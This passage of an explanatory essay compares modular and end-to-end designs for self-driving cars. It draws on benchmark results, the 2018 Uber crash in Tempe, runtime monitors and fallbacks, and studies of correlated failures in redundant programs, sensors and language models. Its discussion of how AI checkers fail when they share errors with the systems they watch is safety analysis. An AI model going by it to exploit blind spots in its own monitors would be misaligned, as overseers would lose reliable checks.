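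The existing results are mixed. *ETA* (2025) reports that modular and hybrid entries scored lower than end-to-end ones on one set of long routes in the CARLA driving simulator, but there were few entries and all scored extremely low. On Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reached a score of 95 with an end-to-end network. The score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. *Ego2Flow* (2026) instead measures how a driving system affects the traffic around it. Two rule-based controllers scored 71.8 and 64.6 on this measure, and the best end-to-end system, which came from the LEAD project, scored 54.2. But the rule-based controllers received traffic information directly from the simulator, so their scores reflect perfect perception, which no real pipeline has.

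One kind of test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) used only cases in which a safe manoeuvre was possible, so any crash was the autopilot's fault. All four end-to-end autopilots had safety failures, including accidents and driving off the road. Four modular autopilots had earlier caused accidents on the same kind of test, and some had also blocked the road or suffered software failures.

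*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 433 scenes reconstructed from real drives. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from its route. Otherwise the score depends on how far the car gets.

| System | Design | Trained in this simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Perception, prediction and planning modules, trained jointly | No | 0.119 |
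| AutoVLA | Vision-language model that plans a path | No | 0.185 |
| WA-JEPA | Planner based on a model of how scenes develop | No | 0.331 |
| DrivoR | Network that scores possible paths | No | 0.349 |
| openpilot | Driver-assistance network with rules for speed | No | 0.377 |
| py123d_garage | End-to-end network | Yes | 0.774 |
| Lao Siji | openpilot's network, partly retrained, with rules for speed | Yes | 0.907 |

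UniAD has the clearest modules and the lowest score, but the score is weak evidence about its design because the first five systems were tested outside their training data. The two trained in the simulator scored far higher than any of those five. None of the seven is a pipeline of separately trained networks. The most useful comparison is between Lao Siji with and without its rule-based layer. Without the layer, it scored 0.785, level with py123d_garage, so its lead came from a hand-written component.

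### What the companies use

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the industry began with many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights. These became impossible to maintain as systems grew, and Waymo moved to fewer, larger models. It did not adopt a single network from pixels to steering, because people can't easily tell how such a network makes decisions.

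Waymo instead uses a hybrid, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One part combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and another interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The parts exchange embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning the model learns, and Waymo trains all the parts together. The model also outputs objects and road features in a fixed format, which Waymo uses to check the model's driving.

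In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios says Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further towards end-to-end networks, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo's head start. Tesla gave up a modular design, although its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, called it "so much easier to debug". According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, his reason was that human values had proved very hard to write into code.

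Both companies abandoned collections of small hand-designed modules, but they disagree about how much structure to keep. Neither Waymo post includes figures for the end-to-end systems the company rejected. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, but that result reflects the whole service, including its sensors and maps, so it can't show how much the architecture contributes.

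### How interfaces cause failures

A module can pass on only the information its output format includes. Kapse gives the example of an object detector that outputs a box and a label but leaves out the surrounding scene. A planner that receives "pedestrian" and a position has no information about whether the person is looking at the car or at a phone. Errors also carry over from one module to the next. If the perception module misclassifies a red traffic light, the planner may choose a path through it even when the planner itself is working correctly.

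Two parts can also be built on incompatible assumptions. When Gao and colleagues passed the network's planned path straight to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. The controller follows planned positions and has no penalty for steering, so when a plan required more braking than the brakes could provide, it compensated by turning the wheel.

End-to-end networks also have internal interfaces, which can be just as badly designed. In an earlier version of Nguyen and colleagues' network, a small component with 64 units followed a much richer one and steered towards the next point on the route. The network predicted speed separately, without using that point. Steering and speed were consistent while the car stayed on its route, as it always did in training, but not after it strayed. Removing the small component raised the network's score from 34.05 to 40.70 on a set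 of 2-kilometre routes.

Nguyen and colleagues found another mismatch between the network and the program whose driving it imitated. The program read vehicles' positions from the simulator, so it could react to hidden ones. Restricting the program to what the network's sensors could detect, and making it more cautious where those sensors are unreliable, had already raised the score on those routes from 22.51 to 34.05.

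### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US transport safety board, one stage of the car's software detected and classified objects, and the next predicted where each object would go from its class and the places where the sensors had already detected it. If an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary.

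| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
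| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds as she walked steadily across the road, but its software never predicted that she would keep crossing. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system had the information that could have prevented the crash but lost it between two stages, because it treated a new label as a new object. It makes sense for a classifier to revise its answer as an object gets closer, and to start a new history when the object really is new. Tests of each stage alone could easily have missed this mistake, for example if the path predictor always received stable labels.

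The car still had room to stop when the software first labelled her a bicycle. It was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and needed roughly 42 metres to stop under its own braking limits, although any delay in the brakes would have used up some of that margin.

The same separation into stages helped investigators afterwards. They could read the label and predicted path at each moment and find the rule that discarded an object's history when its class changed. Uber then changed the software to keep that history. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering might not have had such a rule, but investigators would have had no labels to read.

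### Monitors and fallbacks

Intermediate outputs can also expose a fault while the car is driving. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a monitor that compares these outputs. If the radar module detects an obstacle ahead and the camera module doesn't, the perception system may follow the camera's output and discard the obstacle. The monitor detects the conflict and can infer from the positions and timing that the radar is right.

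Other monitors check the plan. Waymo has a separate validation layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that break them. Lao Siji's rules do something similar for speed:

target speed = min(planned speed, safe speed for the bend, safe speed behind the vehicle ahead)

When Gao and colleagues removed the last of these limits, the number of scenes with a front collision that was the car's fault rose from 15 to 76. Because the network stayed the same, this is good evidence that a simple rule can make a learned driver safer. It doesn't show that networks can't learn to brake, since this one was never given a target for slowing down during training.

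A monitor protects only against faults it doesn't share. The rule for following distance relies on the network's estimate of where the vehicle ahead is, so the rule fails if the network misses that vehicle. Waymo says the decoder that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them. It doesn't say how far the validation layer depends on those signals, and an error in perception could affect both the paths and the signals. Waymo also builds its driver, its simulator and the critic that evaluates its driving from the same underlying model.

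The car in Tempe had a more independent fallback, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. The companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. With that braking disabled, the remaining fallback was the human operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

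### Do separate parts fail separately?

Engineers often rely on redundancy, in which several parts do the same job and the majority wins. If three parts each fail with probability p, and fail independently, then

probability that the vote fails = 3p² − 2p³

With p at 1%, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.03% for the vote. But suppose a tenth of each part's failures come from a fault that all three share. That fault alone makes the vote fail 0.1% of the time, and the total failure rate is about 0.12%, four times what the formula gives.

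*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote programs from the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then ran on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed, but two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, there would have been only about 127 such cases if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

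The students made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its results. Several forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared mistakes occurred at both universities, so separating the programmers hadn't prevented them. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

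*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the rest averaged about 416 failures per million, slightly more than the average single program. Voting evidently did almost nothing when two programs in a group shared the same fault, but removed nearly all failures otherwise.

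Different sensors reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same scenes, with 187,544 labelled objects. The camera network missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar network 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss about 21%, but in fact they both missed 31.2%. Distance explains part of this, since faraway objects are hard for both. But even within 10 metres, both missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 2.9%. (A network had to place its box accurately for a detection to count, and had only a short sequence of images or scans to work with, so a moving car would eventually notice many of these objects.)

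Some faults affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns about software that freezes or delays data before the system combines it. A calibration error can also shift the sensors' measurements relative to each other while every sensor still appears to work normally.

Language models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so better models don't necessarily make better checks on each other. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that errors coincide particularly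 when models share algorithms, training data or an underlying model.

Modules cut from one network share all three, so anyone using a class-wise module to check the network it came from has little reason to expect the two to make independent errors. The robustness experiments raise another concern, because an attacker can target several modules at once.

Redundancy works best where the system can respond safely when redundant programs disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system with two programs, in which the signals turn red if the results differ. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps. The system disconnects if their results differ enough, and the crew can still land without it. Neither response requires knowing which program is right. A car at 45 mph has no equally simple safe response, since braking hard for a false alarm may cause a rear-end crash.

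### Perrow's argument and its limits

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, and are so tightly coupled that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Some writers on AI safety conclude that developers should replace large general models with small specialised modules, load only those that a task needs, and put pauses and checks between them. A fault would then have fewer modules to spread to, and people would have time to notice it.

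The Tempe crash shows that modules and pauses don't loosen a system's coupling if events outside it continue during the pause. Uber's software had both separate stages and a pause. When it detected an emergency, it held back from braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added the pause to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second.

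More modules also mean more possible interactions. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and any pair may interact in a way that nobody has tested. Perrow warned that safety devices add complexity, and the conflict between the two braking systems is an example. Adding a checker suits tasks that can wait, such as an AI agent proposing changes to a company's software, where a delay to check each change does little harm. The checker will still miss errors it shares with the agent.

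### What the guidance asks for

Neither the main road guidance nor the main aviation guidance requires a network to be modular. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from what the vehicle has to do, and assign them to the system's components. They must then provide evidence for the components and the assembled system. The specification treats architecture as one way to reduce risk, for instance by adding redundancy or a monitor.

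The European aviation regulator EASA set out similar expectations in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning and began turning its guidance into formal specifications in late 2025. The paper divides an aircraft system into smaller units, some of which contain trained models. Developers define the conditions in which each unit that contains a model has to work, then provide evidence about the training data, the trained model, the version that runs on the aircraft, and the complete system. If they can't fully explain or assure a model, they can reduce the remaining risk by monitoring its output and switching to a conventional backup.

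Evidence about components can't replace tests of the whole system. Among Gao and colleagues' systems, DrivoR scored best on one version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that judges planned paths on recorded data without letting the system continue driving. When DrivoR did drive in a simulator, it scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes, though part of the gap between the two results comes from the simulator being unfamiliar. For ACAS Xu, tests of the whole system have to include the switches between its networks.

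In its paper, EASA also asks developers to verify that converting or optimising a trained model has not damaged its required properties. Splitting a network into modules would plausibly count as such a change. The developer would then need to test the composed model against every property the original had to meet. If the developer also counted the modules as independent safeguards in the safety argument, they would have to measure how often the modules fail together.
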